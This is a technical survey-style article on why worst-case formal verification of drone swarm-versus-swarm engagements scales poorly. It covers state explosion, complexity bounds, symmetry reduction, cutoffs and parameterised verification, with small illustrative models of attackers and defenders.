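# Scalability limits of worst-case verification for swarm-versus-swarm engagements

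## What a worst-case guarantee about two swarms would claim

A swarm is a force of many autonomous units, usually drones, that coordinate among themselves without a central controller directing each one. An engagement is the joint behaviour of two such forces when they meet, with n units on one's own side and m on the opposing side. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, proves mathematically, rather than by testing, that a system behaves as its designers specified. A worst-case guarantee for an engagement would be a proof that some property holds for every behaviour the model allows the opponent and the environment. The property might be that no enemy drone ever reaches a certain building. It is far from obvious that such a proof can cover a clash between two large forces, and not just the behaviour of individual units.

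People use the word "swarm" loosely. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a commentary on the war in Ukraine, distinguishes swarms by their coordination. A hundred drones that leave together on pre-programmed routes are a large salvo, while drones that exchange information and reassign targets after losses are much closer to a swarm. This distinction also matters for verification, because a drone on a fixed route has more or less one behaviour to examine, whereas a swarm's next move depends on everything its members have encountered so far, including the enemy.

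### Where swarm combat stands

On 9 February 2017 the Georgia Tech Research Institute and the Naval Postgraduate School flew two swarms against each other over Camp Roberts, a National Guard facility in California. Georgia Tech's *Swarms of Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Test New Dogfighting Skills* (2017) describes it as the first live engagement between two swarms of unmanned aircraft. Each team launched ten small foam-wing aircraft, but two on one side had technical trouble, so the match was ten against eight. The teams used identical aircraft with different software. The aircraft could not shoot, so a ground computer determined when one was in a position to attack another. GPS tracking gave each aircraft the positions of the others, which a real enemy would not share. In April the US military's research agency, DARPA, brought three service academies to the same site for battles of up to 25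 against 25, according to its *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities* (2017). Each team guarded a "flag", a large inflatable target on the ground, and scored by making simulated shots, landing on the opponent's flag, and getting many aircraft airborne and keeping them there.

Nearly ten years later, real combat has seen little of this. Militarnyi put Ukraine's current deployments at three, eight or even 25 coordinated systems and judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had reached autonomous swarm warfare at scale. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence institute RUSI, similarly describes the current technology as one operator running many platforms. Machines already fight machines. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reported that Russian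 drones defeated an assault by 28 Ukrainian ground robots. But 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) makes clear that people steered the robots remotely, so the attacking force was not a swarm.

At the Berlin air show in 2026, teams entered autonomous swarms in a live game of capture the flag without direct external control (Drones, *„Capture the Flag“ with UAS swarms*, 2026). In spring 2026, US Africa Command tested a defensive "curtain" of drones against both a lone drone and a coordinated attack. A human operator approved each launch (Weiler, *AFRICOM advances drone swarm defense system in second field test*, 2026), and the command released no confirmed count of interceptions (DroneXL, 2026). Fortem Technologies says that five of its interceptors caught five incoming drones with no human involvement. However, according to Defence Industry Europe's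 *Fortem conducts autonomous counter-drone swarm test using AI-powered SkyDome system*, the incoming drones flew pre-programmed missions, so they could not react to the interceptors as a worst-case attacker would.

### Why testing the two forces separately is not enough

In 2017 the two laboratories were partners, so they could fly both swarms over one range, in three sorties, to compare algorithms. Enemies can't arrange this. Each can test its own force as often as it likes, but only against a stand-in for the other. Georgia Tech's researchers tried their tactics first in a simulator that ran 30 times faster than real time, then on the full software stack, then in the air. A faster simulator allows more simulated battles, but the simulated enemy still does only what its programmers thought of or what a learning algorithm happened to find.

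In their survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue that testing and simulation alone cannot establish that an autonomous robot is correct, or supply enough evidence to certify it. The survey covers model checking for the certification of pilotless aircraft and a probabilistic analysis of a swarm of foraging robots, among other work. Verifying a swarm that faces an enemy is a different problem from verifying foraging robots, which have none.

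A second worry is that two swarms could start a fight nobody wanted. Suppose one side's drones approach any unknown aircraft to identify it, and the other side's drones fire at anything that comes within 100 metres. Either rule looks defensible, and each side may have tested its own thoroughly. Together, the two rules start a battle in seconds, before anyone on either side has decided to fight. No amount of work on one force alone would reveal this unless the testers happened to guess the other side's rule.

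### A model small enough to check by hand

Verification starts from a model, and the natural building block for modeling swarms is a template, a finite description of one unit. Any number of copies of a template may take part. Two templates are enough here, one for attackers and one for defenders. An attacker is *far*, *near*, *arrived* or *down*. A defender guards a base and is *ready* or *reloading*. All attackers start *far* and all defenders start *ready*.

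Play goes in rounds, and the defenders act first. A ready defender may fire at one near attacker, and then needs the whole next round to reload. For now, every shot hits and takes down its target. After the defenders act, each surviving attacker either holds its position or advances one step, from far to near or from near to arrived.

A state of the engagement lists the condition of every unit, for example "defender ready, attacker far". A transition is a step from one state to a possible next one, and several may leave the same state because the attacker has a choice. A run is a sequence of states that the transitions permit. The property of interest, "no attacker ever arrives", is a safety property, which means it states that some bad state is never reached.

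Now let the defender follow a strategy, a rule that fixes a side's next action from what it has observed so far. Its strategy is to fire as soon as the attacker is near. With one unit on each side there are eight combinations of local states, and only four of them can occur:

- defender ready, attacker far
- defender ready, attacker near
- defender reloading, attacker down
- defender ready, attacker down

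None of the four reachable states contains "arrived", so the property holds however long the attacker waits and whenever it moves. Automatically checking every reachable state of a model against a stated property is called model checking. Because it follows every transition open to the attacker, it covers all the attacker's strategies without listing them one by one, but the number of states rises very steeply with the number of units.

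A safety property is a modest claim, and satisfying one is different from winning. "The defender eventually destroys the attacker" is not a safety property, and it is false in this model because the attacker can stay far away forever. In the opening game of the 2017 tournament, as DARPA describes it, the Air Force beat the Army by 58 points to 30. However, one Army aircraft landed on the Air Force's flag, while no Air Force aircraft landed on the Army's. The Army therefore satisfied the safety property "no enemy ever lands on our flag" in that game, and the Air Force violated it despite winning. One violation is enough to refute a safety property, but the Army's success in one game does almost nothing to prove that the property would hold in every game.

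### Checking a strategy and searching for one

In an example with two defenders and two attackers, the defenders follow a slightly flawed rule: every ready defender fires at the near attacker with the lowest number. If both attackers advance together, both defenders then hit attacker 1, and attacker 2 reaches the base. A model checker would find this two-round run and report it as a counterexample.

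The defenders' rule is at fault. If each defender is instead assigned one attacker and holds its fire until that attacker comes near, no attacker gets through. This assumes that the defenders can tell the attackers apart and agree on the assignments, which real units may not manage under jamming. Finding the better rule is a different task from checking the first. Computer scientists call it synthesis, the search for a strategy that meets a specification against every opponent.

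Failure also means something different for the two tasks. When a check fails, the designers learn that one strategy is faulty, and they can try another. When a synthesis procedure that is guaranteed to find a strategy if one exists finds none, they learn that no strategy satisfies the property, at least in that model with those units. They then need more defenders, better ones, or a weaker property. Synthesis is usually the harder computation because it has to weigh each of the defenders' possible choices against every reply, while a check takes the defenders' choices as fixed and follows only the opponent's.

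### One unit, one force, or the whole engagement

"Verified" can mean quite different things when someone applies the word to a swarm, depending on whose behaviour the proof is about.

The narrowest claim is about one unit, for example that a defender in the model never fires at an attacker that is still far away. The autopilots in the February 2017 trial had built-in limits of this sort, such as airspace boundaries.

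A claim about one's own force concerns how its units behave together, such as that no two defenders ever fire at the same target or that no two friendly aircraft collide. Software already in use at the front in Ukraine calculates routes for a whole group of cargo drones to prevent collisions, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). Calculating these routes does not prove that the drones will never collide, but it is clear what a proof would have to show.

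An engagement claim is about the outcome the two forces produce together, such as "no attacker ever arrives." It does not follow from the unit claim and the force claim. When three attackers face two defenders that use the better rule, the third attacker reaches the base even though each defender fires only at a near attacker (the unit claim) and the defenders never waste two shots on one target (the force claim).

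### The engagement claim in full

Let φ stand for the property, s for a strategy of one's own side and t for a strategy of the opposing side. For given numbers n and m, the engagement claim is:

∃s ∀t : every run of n own units following s against m opposing units following t satisfies φ.

Under a worst-case guarantee, one swarm has a single strategy, s, that ensures the property against every strategy the opposing swarm could use. If the designers have already chosen s, verification only has to check that s does this.

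The meaning of the guarantee depends largely on the order of its two quantifiers. Suppose a base has two gates, and a single defender must choose one at the same moment as the attacker. Every attack plan can be stopped by guarding the gate the attacker chooses, but no single defence stops both plans. The weaker statement, ∀t ∃s, is therefore true here, but it helps only a defender who knows the attacker's plan in advance, and a worst-case guarantee has to hold without that knowledge.

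The formula also fixes the numbers and leaves out chance. In a paper on swarms, "for all cases" may mean every number of opponents, every behaviour of opponents or every outcome of chance, so a reader should check which it covers. A result can easily cover one of these without the others. The check of one defender against one attacker covered every behaviour but only one number. A simulation with one to 100 attackers covers many numbers, but if they all fly the same route, it tests a single behaviour.

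When hits depend on chance, the guarantee has to be stated as a probability. Suppose each shot hits with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A single attacker that keeps advancing then gets through one time in ten, so the original claim is false. The weaker claim that replaces it is that some defence strategy s keeps the probability of φ at 0.9 or more against every attacker strategy t. If 25 attackers rush 25 defenders together, as many on each side as in the battle flown in 2017, all 25 shots have to hit. The best probability that the defence can guarantee then falls from 0.9 to 0.9 to the power of 25, or about 7 percent.

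One can instead require safety for every possible random outcome, as if an adversary chose which shots miss. If any number of shots may miss, no number of defenders is enough. If the model allows at most one miss in the whole engagement, 2m defenders are enough against m attackers, and fewer are not. All the attackers may approach at once, and the defenders fire together without knowing which shot will miss, so every attacker needs two shots.

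Almost no property worth having holds for all n and m. In the example where shots always hit, if m is larger than n, the attackers all advance together, the defenders stop n of them, and the remaining m − n arrive, whatever s is. Most real defences have the same weakness, because each unit can deal with only a limited number of opponents in a given time and a large enough attacking swarm overwhelms them. The claims that do hold for all n and m tend to be about what one's own units do, such as never firing twice at one target, rather than what the enemy fails to do.

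A useful engagement claim therefore has to relate n to m. In the model with perfect shots, the defence holds exactly when m ≤ n. But in the second game of the 2017 tournament, the Navy fielded 20 aircraft against the Army's 25 and won by 70 points to 37, so for real forces the relation must also depend on what the units can do and how well they coordinate.

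## How the number of states grows when two forces are modelled together

For one defender and one attacker, a complete check meant examining eight combinations of local states. Model checking works in principle for any fixed numbers of defenders and attackers, but it becomes impractical at modest numbers because each added unit multiplies the number of states. Computer scientists call this exponential growth "state explosion".

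### Counting states and moves

If each unit has k local states, n own units and m opposing units together have k^(n+m) possible combinations, each of which is one global state of the engagement. *Substrate-Timing-Independence for Meta-State Stability of Distributed Robotic Swarms* (2025) gives the same formula for a single swarm of identical robots. It adds that some combinations are illegal, meaning that the robots' states are inconsistent with one another. A safety check must show that the swarm never enters such a combination.

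The number of joint moves grows in the same way. If every unit picks one of *a* actions at each step, each global state has up to *a*^(*n*+*m*) joint moves.

With 50 units on each side, ten local states and five actions per unit, the model has 10^100 global states and about 8 × 10^69 joint moves from each state. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so no computer will ever hold a list of these states. A computer a thousand times faster can process a thousand times as many states in the same time, which is enough for only three more units.

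The real figures are somewhat lower. If the designers have fixed the defenders' strategy, only the attackers' choices branch, which leaves 5^50, or about 9 × 10^34, joint moves per state. If that strategy relies on memory of earlier rounds, the memory becomes part of the state and increases the number of states. Some combinations also never occur, like four of the eight in the one-against-one model. But even if half of every unit's local states were eliminated, 5^100 global states would remain.

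### What symmetry saves

When the units on a side are interchangeable, it does not matter which drones are reloading, only how many. A checker can then merge all global states that differ only by a swap of units on the same side.

A force of 50 units can be distributed among ten local states in C(59,9) ways, or about 1.26 × 10^10. Each distribution can be drawn as a row of the 50 units, sorted by local state, with nine dividers separating the ten groups. The row has 59 places, and each choice of nine places for the dividers gives a different distribution. Two such forces have C(59,9)^2 joint distributions, or about 1.6 × 10^20.

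| Units on each side | All global states (k = 10) | States after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^20 | 8.5 × 10^9 |
| 25 | 10^50 | 2.8 × 10^15 |
| 50 | 10^100 | 1.6 × 10^20 |

Merging greatly reduces the number of states and slows its growth. Going from 25 to 50 units a side squares the full count but multiplies the merged count by only about 57,000. Checking ten against ten becomes feasible, but checking fifty against fifty would still take about 5,000 years at a billion states per second.

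Ten local states, however, are too few to include much about a drone's position. Adding a grid of 100 positions, two ammunition levels and five fuel levels gives each unit 10 × 100 × 2 × 5 = 10,000 local states. The full count for 50 against 50 is then 10^400, and merging states that differ only in the order of units within each force reduces it only to about 10^271. Each force of 50 units has 50! possible orders, so merging can never reduce the count by more than a factor of (50!)^2, or about 9 × 10^128. With so many local states, two drones are rarely in the same one, so recording how many units are in each state takes hardly less space than recording the state of every unit.

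Communication links increase the number of states even faster, because each link belongs to a pair of drones, and fifty drones form 1,225 pairs. If each link is either up or down, one force has 2^1225, or about 10^369, possible networks. About 10^304 remain after merging those that differ only in how the drones are numbered.

A strategy can also break symmetry. Under the better rule for the small model, each defender waits for its own assigned attacker. Swapping two attackers then changes which attacker each defender may fire at, so a checker can swap only whole defender-attacker pairs.

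### What complexity theory rules out

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory that any algorithm needs to solve them, suggests that even a cleverer algorithm is unlikely to avoid the explosion in the number of states altogether.

A safety check determines whether any run leads from the initial state to a bad one. This problem, called reachability, is PSPACE-complete for a system of several finite processes running together. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, which here is the short description of the individual units. Reachability is in PSPACE because a procedure can follow a run while storing little more than the current global state, which for 50 against 50 is just 100 local states. The procedure may still need exponential time. "Complete" means that every other problem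 in PSPACE can be translated into reachability, so a fast algorithm for reachability would give fast solutions to them all.

Few computer scientists expect such an algorithm, but nobody has proved that none exists. Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 2026) that even the better-known P versus NP question is still open. That question asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE.

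Synthesis is harder because it requires solving a two-player reachability game, in which one force tries to steer the engagement into a target state and the other tries to prevent it. On a system of several processes, this problem is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm provably takes exponential time on some instances. Following one run at a time is no longer enough, and the game may last for exponentially many rounds.

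For a fixed number of processes, the obvious algorithm takes polynomial time, but the exponent is the number of processes. In *A Parametric Analysis of the State-Explosion Problem in Model Checking*, Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (2005) examined whether another algorithm could keep the exponent constant, so that the number of processes affects only a multiplying factor. They found this very probably impossible for all the problems they studied, and certainly impossible for some. One of these is a game in which two players take turns jumping pebbles over each other on a network, trying to reach a target point. Its exponent must grow with the number of pebbles. Adachi, Iwata and Kasai (1984) had already proved a lower bound of this kind for certain games in *Some combinatorial game problems require Omega(n^k) time*.

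These results apply to the hardest systems that can be built from such processes, and an actual engagement may be easier to verify. Demri and colleagues prove that reachability is hard by making a group of processes simulate a computer, with one process for each square of its memory tape, so every process has a distinct role. A swarm of interchangeable drones with ten local states cannot do this, which is why the merged counts grow much more slowly. Once drones have positions, assigned targets and individual links, they begin to resemble the processes in the proof.

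### Checking without listing every state

Practical tools try to reach a verdict without visiting the states one by one.

Symbolic model checking uses formulas to describe whole sets of states. In the model with ten local states, the short formula "no defender is reloading" covers about 5 × 10^97 of the 10^100 states. Checkers usually store such formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are compressed flow charts of yes-or-no questions about the state. The checker computes the set of states reachable in one step, then two, and so on, storing each set as a single diagram. This works very well when the reachable states form a regular pattern, but otherwise the diagram can grow exponentially.

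A better data structure would not cure this. *The size of BDDs and other data structures in temporal logics model checking* proves that no data structure of polynomial size can represent the required set of states for every model and every property, if looking up a state is to remain fast. (The proof has to assume that PSPACE problems are hard. Otherwise the description of the model would itself be such a data structure.)

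In SAT-based methods, the checker writes a Boolean formula that is satisfiable exactly when some run of, say, 20 steps ends in a bad state. It passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy it. Four bits encode ten local states and three bits encode five actions, so 50 against 50 over 20 steps takes about 14,400 variables, plus some auxiliary ones. Solvers often find counterexamples in formulas of this size. But finding none proves safety only for the first 20 steps, and the shortest run to a bad state may be exponentially long. SAT also suits checking better than synthesis, because a satisfying assignment describes only one run, and a strategy has to work against every run the enemy might choose.

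In October 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes as the hypothesis that SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. This makes no practical difference to verification so far. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) calculates that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer's memory could hold an input that large. The disproof also doesn't affect the exponential lower bound for games, which never depended on the hypothesis.

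Partial-order reduction also shrinks the search, by skipping redundant orderings of independent steps. If 100 drones each take one step that affects no other drone, the steps can happen in 100! orders, which together pass through 2^100 different states but all end in the same one. As long as the property being checked does not depend on the order, the checker can follow just one order and visit 101 states. In combat, however, the order often matters. An attacker may reach its target if it advances before the defender fires, but may be shot down if the defender fires first. When two forces interact heavily, the checker can therefore skip few orderings.

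### How large the checked swarms have been

The worst case might be rare, so tools' measured performance matters too. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, ran MCMAS, a symbolic model checker, on increasingly large groups of robots. Each robot moves along its own track of eight positions. Its sensor may be off by one, and it halts when the sensor reads 3 or more. They checked whether a robot that halts always knows that every other robot is in the goal region, positions 2 to 4. Here, a robot "knows" something if it is true in every global state that looks the same to that robot. They used a 2.2 GHz PC and a one-hour time limit.

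| Robots | States | Ordered pairs of robots in the property | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 201 | 2 | 0 s (rounded) |
| 30 | 1.26 × 10^27 | 870 | 18 s |
| 60 | 3.59 × 10^57 | 3,540 | 868 s |
| 90 | not finished | 8,010 | over 1 hour |

The result for 60 robots is a success for symbolic methods, since no program could visit 10^57 states individually. Between 30 and 60 robots, each additional robot multiplied the number of states by about ten, while the total running time rose only 48-fold. At 90 robots, the checker did not finish building the model. These robots also have no enemy and barely interact. They keep in step with one another, but each has its own track. Kouvaros and Lomuscio avoided the growth in states here by proving a cutoff, a number of robots (in this case two) for which checking the property shows whether it holds for all larger groups.

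Verification is harder when the model includes continuous quantities. In *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems*, Schupp, Leofante and colleagues (2022) modelled robots as hybrid automata, which combine discrete modes with values that change continuously over time. Reachability for hybrid automata is undecidable in general, so no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Their tool therefore computes a set that is guaranteed to contain every state reachable within given bounds, but may contain others.

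Each robot in the study has a rising clock. When the clock reaches a threshold, the robot flashes a light and the clock resets to zero. Every flash pushes the other robots' clocks forward, until all the robots flash together, as some fireflies do. The study's aim was to prove that this synchronisation occurs.

The first models handled at most seven robots, and for too few steps to show synchronisation. One cause was that after each flash, the other robots went back to waiting one at a time, which added redundant transitions for every possible order. Making them return together cut the number of transitions for eight robots from 58,728 to 1,032. After several more optimisations, the tool proved synchronisation for 280 robots in 232 seconds.

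In that proof, however, every clock started at one exact value. The researchers then let each clock start anywhere in a small interval, as narrow as a hundredth of its range. The tool still verified two robots in every setting they tried, but with three robots it hit the 60-second limit every time. A set of possible clock values can include values on both sides of the threshold, so the analysis has to follow both the case where the robot flashes and the case where it doesn't, and each case can then branch again.

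The three-robot result is more relevant to an engagement, because a worst-case guarantee has to hold for attackers that may appear anywhere in some region, at any time within some period. An exact starting point describes a single scenario, which a simulation could also cover.

The more closely a model follows the robots' actual software, the smaller the swarms tend to be. Schupp and colleagues report that earlier probabilistic model checking, with models very close to the real controllers, was feasible for fewer than four robots. Computers and tools have improved since then, but a recent example, *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025), still covers only five robots, with no opponent. The robots run on ROS2, a common software framework for robots. The checker explored the full state space for three combinations of speeds and waiting times and found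 that each satisfied the required properties. All five simulation runs were consistent with these results. Another approach is to prove less and do it during operation, as in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026), where robots check for impending collisions as they move.

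## Proving a property for every swarm size

All the checks so far cover a fixed number of units, but a real force rarely has a fixed size, because drones fail on the launch pad, get shot down or arrive late. Parameterised verification checks whether a property φ holds for every size at once. Formally, it checks whether S(n) satisfies φ for all n ≥ 1, where S(n) is the system made of n copies of a template.

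Checking swarm sizes one at a time cannot prove that a property holds for every size. The search will eventually find a fault if one exists, but otherwise it never ends, and it never proves anything about the sizes it hasn't reached. Kouvaros (2015) points out in *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems* that additional agents may interfere with the others in unpredictable ways and break a property that held without them.

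### Why no algorithm solves every case

Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that whether a property holds for every swarm size is undecidable in general. One way to see why is to design a swarm of drones that simulates a computer.

A Minsky machine is a simple computer with a finite program and two counters, which hold whole numbers of any size. The program can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether the counter is zero. These operations are enough to carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, so no algorithm can tell, for every such program, whether it halts.

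One drone can run the program while the others serve as its memory. Each memory drone is *idle*, *red* or *blue*. The number of red drones is the value of one counter, and the number of blue drones is the value of the other. To add one to the red counter, the program drone meets an idle drone, which turns red. To subtract one, it meets a red drone, which turns idle. To test for zero, it checks that no drone is red. If it needs an idle drone and there is none, the swarm is stuck.

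A program that halts takes finitely many steps, so its counters stay below some bound and a large enough swarm can run it to the end. No swarm can do this for a program that runs forever, so the safety property "the program drone never halts" holds for every n exactly when the program never halts. An algorithm for parameterised verification would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any single n, though, the swarm has finitely many states, so a model checker can in principle decide whether the property holds.

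The test for zero causes the difficulty. Meeting a red drone proves that at least one exists, but no number of meetings can prove that none is left. Without the test, the program drone can only guess that a counter is empty, and a wrong guess takes it down a branch that the real machine would not follow. Zero tests arise naturally in combat rules, such as "advance once no defender is ready" and "go home when no target is left".

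*Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (Roupin, 2026) studies networks in which all units follow the same template and share counters that start at zero. With several counters and zero tests, it is undecidable whether any unit can ever reach a given state. Without zero tests, the same question can be answered in polynomial time. The undecidability proof needs a trick because identical units offer no obvious candidate for the program drone. If one counter started at one instead of zero, the first unit to subtract from it would be singled out, and the problem without zero tests would require much more computation.

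Timing can also determine whether safety is decidable. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) studied a fixed number of robots on a ring-shaped track of unknown length, so the parameter is the size of the arena, not of the swarm. The robots are identical, remember nothing and can see where all the others are. Each one repeatedly looks, computes a move of at most one position, and makes it. In the asynchronous version, any amount of time may pass between looking and moving, so a robot may act on an outdated view. Safety is undecidable in this version. The proof uses 42 robots to simulate a two-counter machine, with the distances between robots as the counter values. One robot looks at the start and delays its move, another moves only when the machine halts, and the two then collide.

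Safety is decidable if all the robots look and move together, have no memory, and may start in any configuration that is not already bad. If such robots can ever reach a bad configuration, some permitted start leads to one in a single step. Sangnier and colleagues wrote the question of whether such a step exists as a formula about adding whole numbers and gave it to a solver. The solver proved that a three-robot exploration algorithm is free of collisions on every ring of more than ten positions. On rings of fixed size, it also found previously unknown bugs in a related algorithm for 7, 8, 9, 10 and 12 robots. When the starting configuration is given, however, safety is undecidable even if the robots look and move together.

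### Cutoffs

Many systems are easier to verify than the drone computer because they have a cutoff, a number c such that, for every n ≥ c, S(n) satisfies φ exactly when S(c) does. Checking the sizes from 1 to c then shows whether φ holds at every size.

Suppose every drone starts *searching* and can switch to *tracking* by itself. When two tracking drones meet, one becomes *leading* and the other goes back to searching. When two leading drones meet, each misidentifies the other as the operator's relay, and one starts *striking*. The property to check is that no drone ever strikes.

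A single drone can only search and track. Two drones can produce one leader, but the other drone then has no one left to track with, so the property still holds. With three drones, the two that are not leading can produce a second leader, the leaders can meet, and one of them can strike. In a larger swarm, three drones can follow the same steps while the rest keep searching. The property therefore holds for one or two drones and fails for three or more, so the cutoff is 3 and testing this software on two drones would never reveal the fault.

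Some systems have no cutoff. If drones pair off permanently, "at least one drone is always unpaired" holds for every odd n and fails for every even n. *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) examines when an algorithm can decide whether a cutoff exists for systems whose units interact in pairs. It also notes that verifying a property for all sizes is sometimes easier than verifying it for one known size. When the size is open, a checker looking for a fault can assume as many other units as the fault requires and doesn't have to count them.

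Even where a cutoff exists, someone has to find it and prove it correct. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (2013) corrects a published cutoff of 2k for properties of k units in a ring, which holds only for properties that do not mix "for every unit" with "there is a unit". If a cutoff is too low, checking swarms up to that size can give a false guarantee about larger ones. Kouvaros developed procedures that find cutoffs automatically. All are sound, but the general one for units that act one at a time is incomplete, so it may give no verdict on a correct system.

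### Systems for which an algorithm exists

*Reasoning about Systems with Many Processes* (German and Sistla, 1992) gave the first fully automatic methods for verifying systems with any number of communicating processes. If all units are identical and communicate by meeting in pairs, verification takes time polynomial in the size of the template.

For a safety property, the four-state example shows why. A procedure can list the states that some drone can occupy in a large enough swarm, starting with "searching". It adds "tracking" because searching drones can start tracking, then "leading" because two trackers can meet, and then "striking". Each new state only requires enough drones in states already listed, and a larger swarm can always supply them. Each state is added at most once, so the procedure ends quickly, and it never examines a particular n.

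The method also works for several templates, such as attackers and defenders, with any number of copies of each. But those numbers are independent, so the method cannot use a condition like m ≤ n, which most useful claims about engagements depend on.

Token rings are tractable for a different reason. The drones form a circle and pass round a single token, and only the drone holding it may act, for example by firing. To one drone in a ring of fifty, the other 49 look like a single neighbour that keeps the token for a while and then returns it. So if a property concerns one drone at a time and does not count steps, it holds either in every ring of two or more drones or in none of them. This covers "every drone waiting to fire eventually may", but not "every drone may fire within ten steps". *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) uses this cutoff of 2 to design ring protocols.

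The cutoff reduces synthesis to finding a template that works in a ring of two, but the problem remains undecidable. The template may need any number of states, so the procedure in the case study tries larger and larger templates. It finds a solution if there is one, and otherwise runs forever.

If all units move in lockstep, proving a property for every swarm size is decidable even with a central controller. Emerson and Namjoshi showed this for one controller and any number of identical units in *Automatic Verification of Parameterized Synchronous Systems* (1996). The problem is PSPACE-complete, as is reachability for a fixed set of processes. The proof only needs to track which local states contain at least one unit, which is a form of counter abstraction.

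In all these cases, adding units never removes a behaviour. The theory of well-structured systems formalizes this property. One state of the swarm is larger than another if it has at least as many units in every local state. In a well-structured system, whatever the swarm can do from one state it can also do from any larger state, because the extra units can stay idle.

A checker can then work backwards from the bad states. In the example, a state is bad if at least one drone is striking. The state before it must have at least two leading drones, and the one before that at least one leading and two tracking. Working back further leads to at least three searching drones, the cutoff found by hand. At each stage, a short list of minimal states describes infinitely many larger ones. Dickson's lemma ensures that such lists cannot keep growing, so the search ends. Abdulla, Cerans, Jonsson and Tsay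 proved general theorems of this kind in 1996.

A zero test breaks this property, because an extra red drone blocks the move "continue if no drone is red". Physical crowding also breaks it if an extra drone can get in another's way.

### What counting costs

*Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) shows that a small change to a model, such as adding a single unit that differs from the rest, can drastically change how long verification takes. If German and Sistla's identical units also communicate in pairs with one control process, the running time rises from polynomial to double exponential in the size of the templates. Because there is only one controller, a larger swarm no longer supplies more of everything, and the checker has to keep count.

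The standard model for a swarm of any size is a vector addition system with states, which is equivalent to a Petri net. It has one counter for each local state, which holds the number of units in that state. When a drone goes from searching to tracking, the searching counter falls by one and the tracking counter rises by one. No counter can fall below zero, and the system cannot test whether a counter is zero.

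The difficulty of verification depends on whether the property specifies minimum or exact numbers of units. Coverability is the problem of deciding whether the swarm can reach a state with at least a given number of units in each of certain local states, for example at least one attacker that has arrived. This problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it needs memory exponential in the size of the model. Reachability is the same problem with exact numbers, for example one attacker arrived and no other unit left. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021) shows that its worst-case running time grows like the Ackermann function, which outgrows every tower of exponentials of fixed height. The function's value at (4, 2) already has 19,729 digits. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019) proves a smaller upper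 bound, on the same scale of fast-growing functions, when the number of counters is fixed. For ten counters, even that bound far exceeds the time and memory available to any computer.

Reachability amounts to coverability plus a test for zero at the end of the run. Adding that test makes the problem require an astronomical amount of computation, and allowing unlimited zero tests during the run makes it undecidable.

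Most safety properties only need coverability, since one attacker at the base is enough to violate "no attacker ever arrives". Deadlock is harder to check because it means that no unit in the swarm can move, and German and Sistla proved that showing this is as hard as reachability.

The difficulty of verification also depends on the network's shape. For units that meet in pairs along the branches of a tree, as in a chain of command, *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (2026) shows that safety checking is EXPSPACE-complete if runs have a fixed number of phases. If the tree's depth is bounded instead, the complexity is again on the scale of fast-growing functions that includes Ackermann's.

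All these figures are worst cases over all templates, and they describe how the computation needed grows with the size of the template, not the number of drones. A template with a handful of states may be easy to verify, but one with 10,000 local states, enough to record a rough position and fuel level, has 10,000 counters.

### Properties that depend on having enough drones

Some collective behaviour appears or survives only at certain swarm sizes. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), Kouvaros and Lomuscio give the example of a simple rule that might keep ten flying robots in formation but fail when an eleventh joins. They define an emergence threshold for a property as a number t such that the property holds in every swarm of t or more robots, whether or not it holds in smaller ones.

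Their procedure first computes a swarm size at and above which the answer stays the same, and then model checks a swarm of that size. If the property holds, that size is an emergence threshold. If it fails, it also fails for all larger swarms. The procedure is sound and complete for their class of models.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried the method on Beta, an algorithm meant to gather robots into a group, in an arena of 5 by 5 cells whose edges wrap around. They checked whether every robot knows it will eventually be connected to every other robot for good. The computed size was 16, and the check failed, so the property does not emerge at any size. This is hardly a fair test of the algorithm. Beta has a robot turn back when too few of its neighbours can still see a robot it has lost, but the example set the required number to zero, so under the rule as they state it, the robots never turn back.

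The completeness proof relies on a larger swarm being able to do everything a smaller one can. Once the swarm has more robots than the property mentions, adding robots can therefore break a worst-case guarantee, a claim about every run, but can never establish one. Defenders, however, normally gain from numbers. For example, in the model with perfect shots, two defenders stop two attackers and one does not. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's model cannot express this directly because a robot responds to which actions occur around it, not to how many robots perform them, so two identical shots count as one. The model also lets any number of robots share 25 cells without obstructing each other.

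Simulations model numbers and space more realistically. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) looked for "scaling break points", sizes at which adding drones stops improving performance or starts to reduce it. Their own simulations show thresholds and saturation. For actual declines in performance, they cite earlier work, such as research on crowding among foraging robots.

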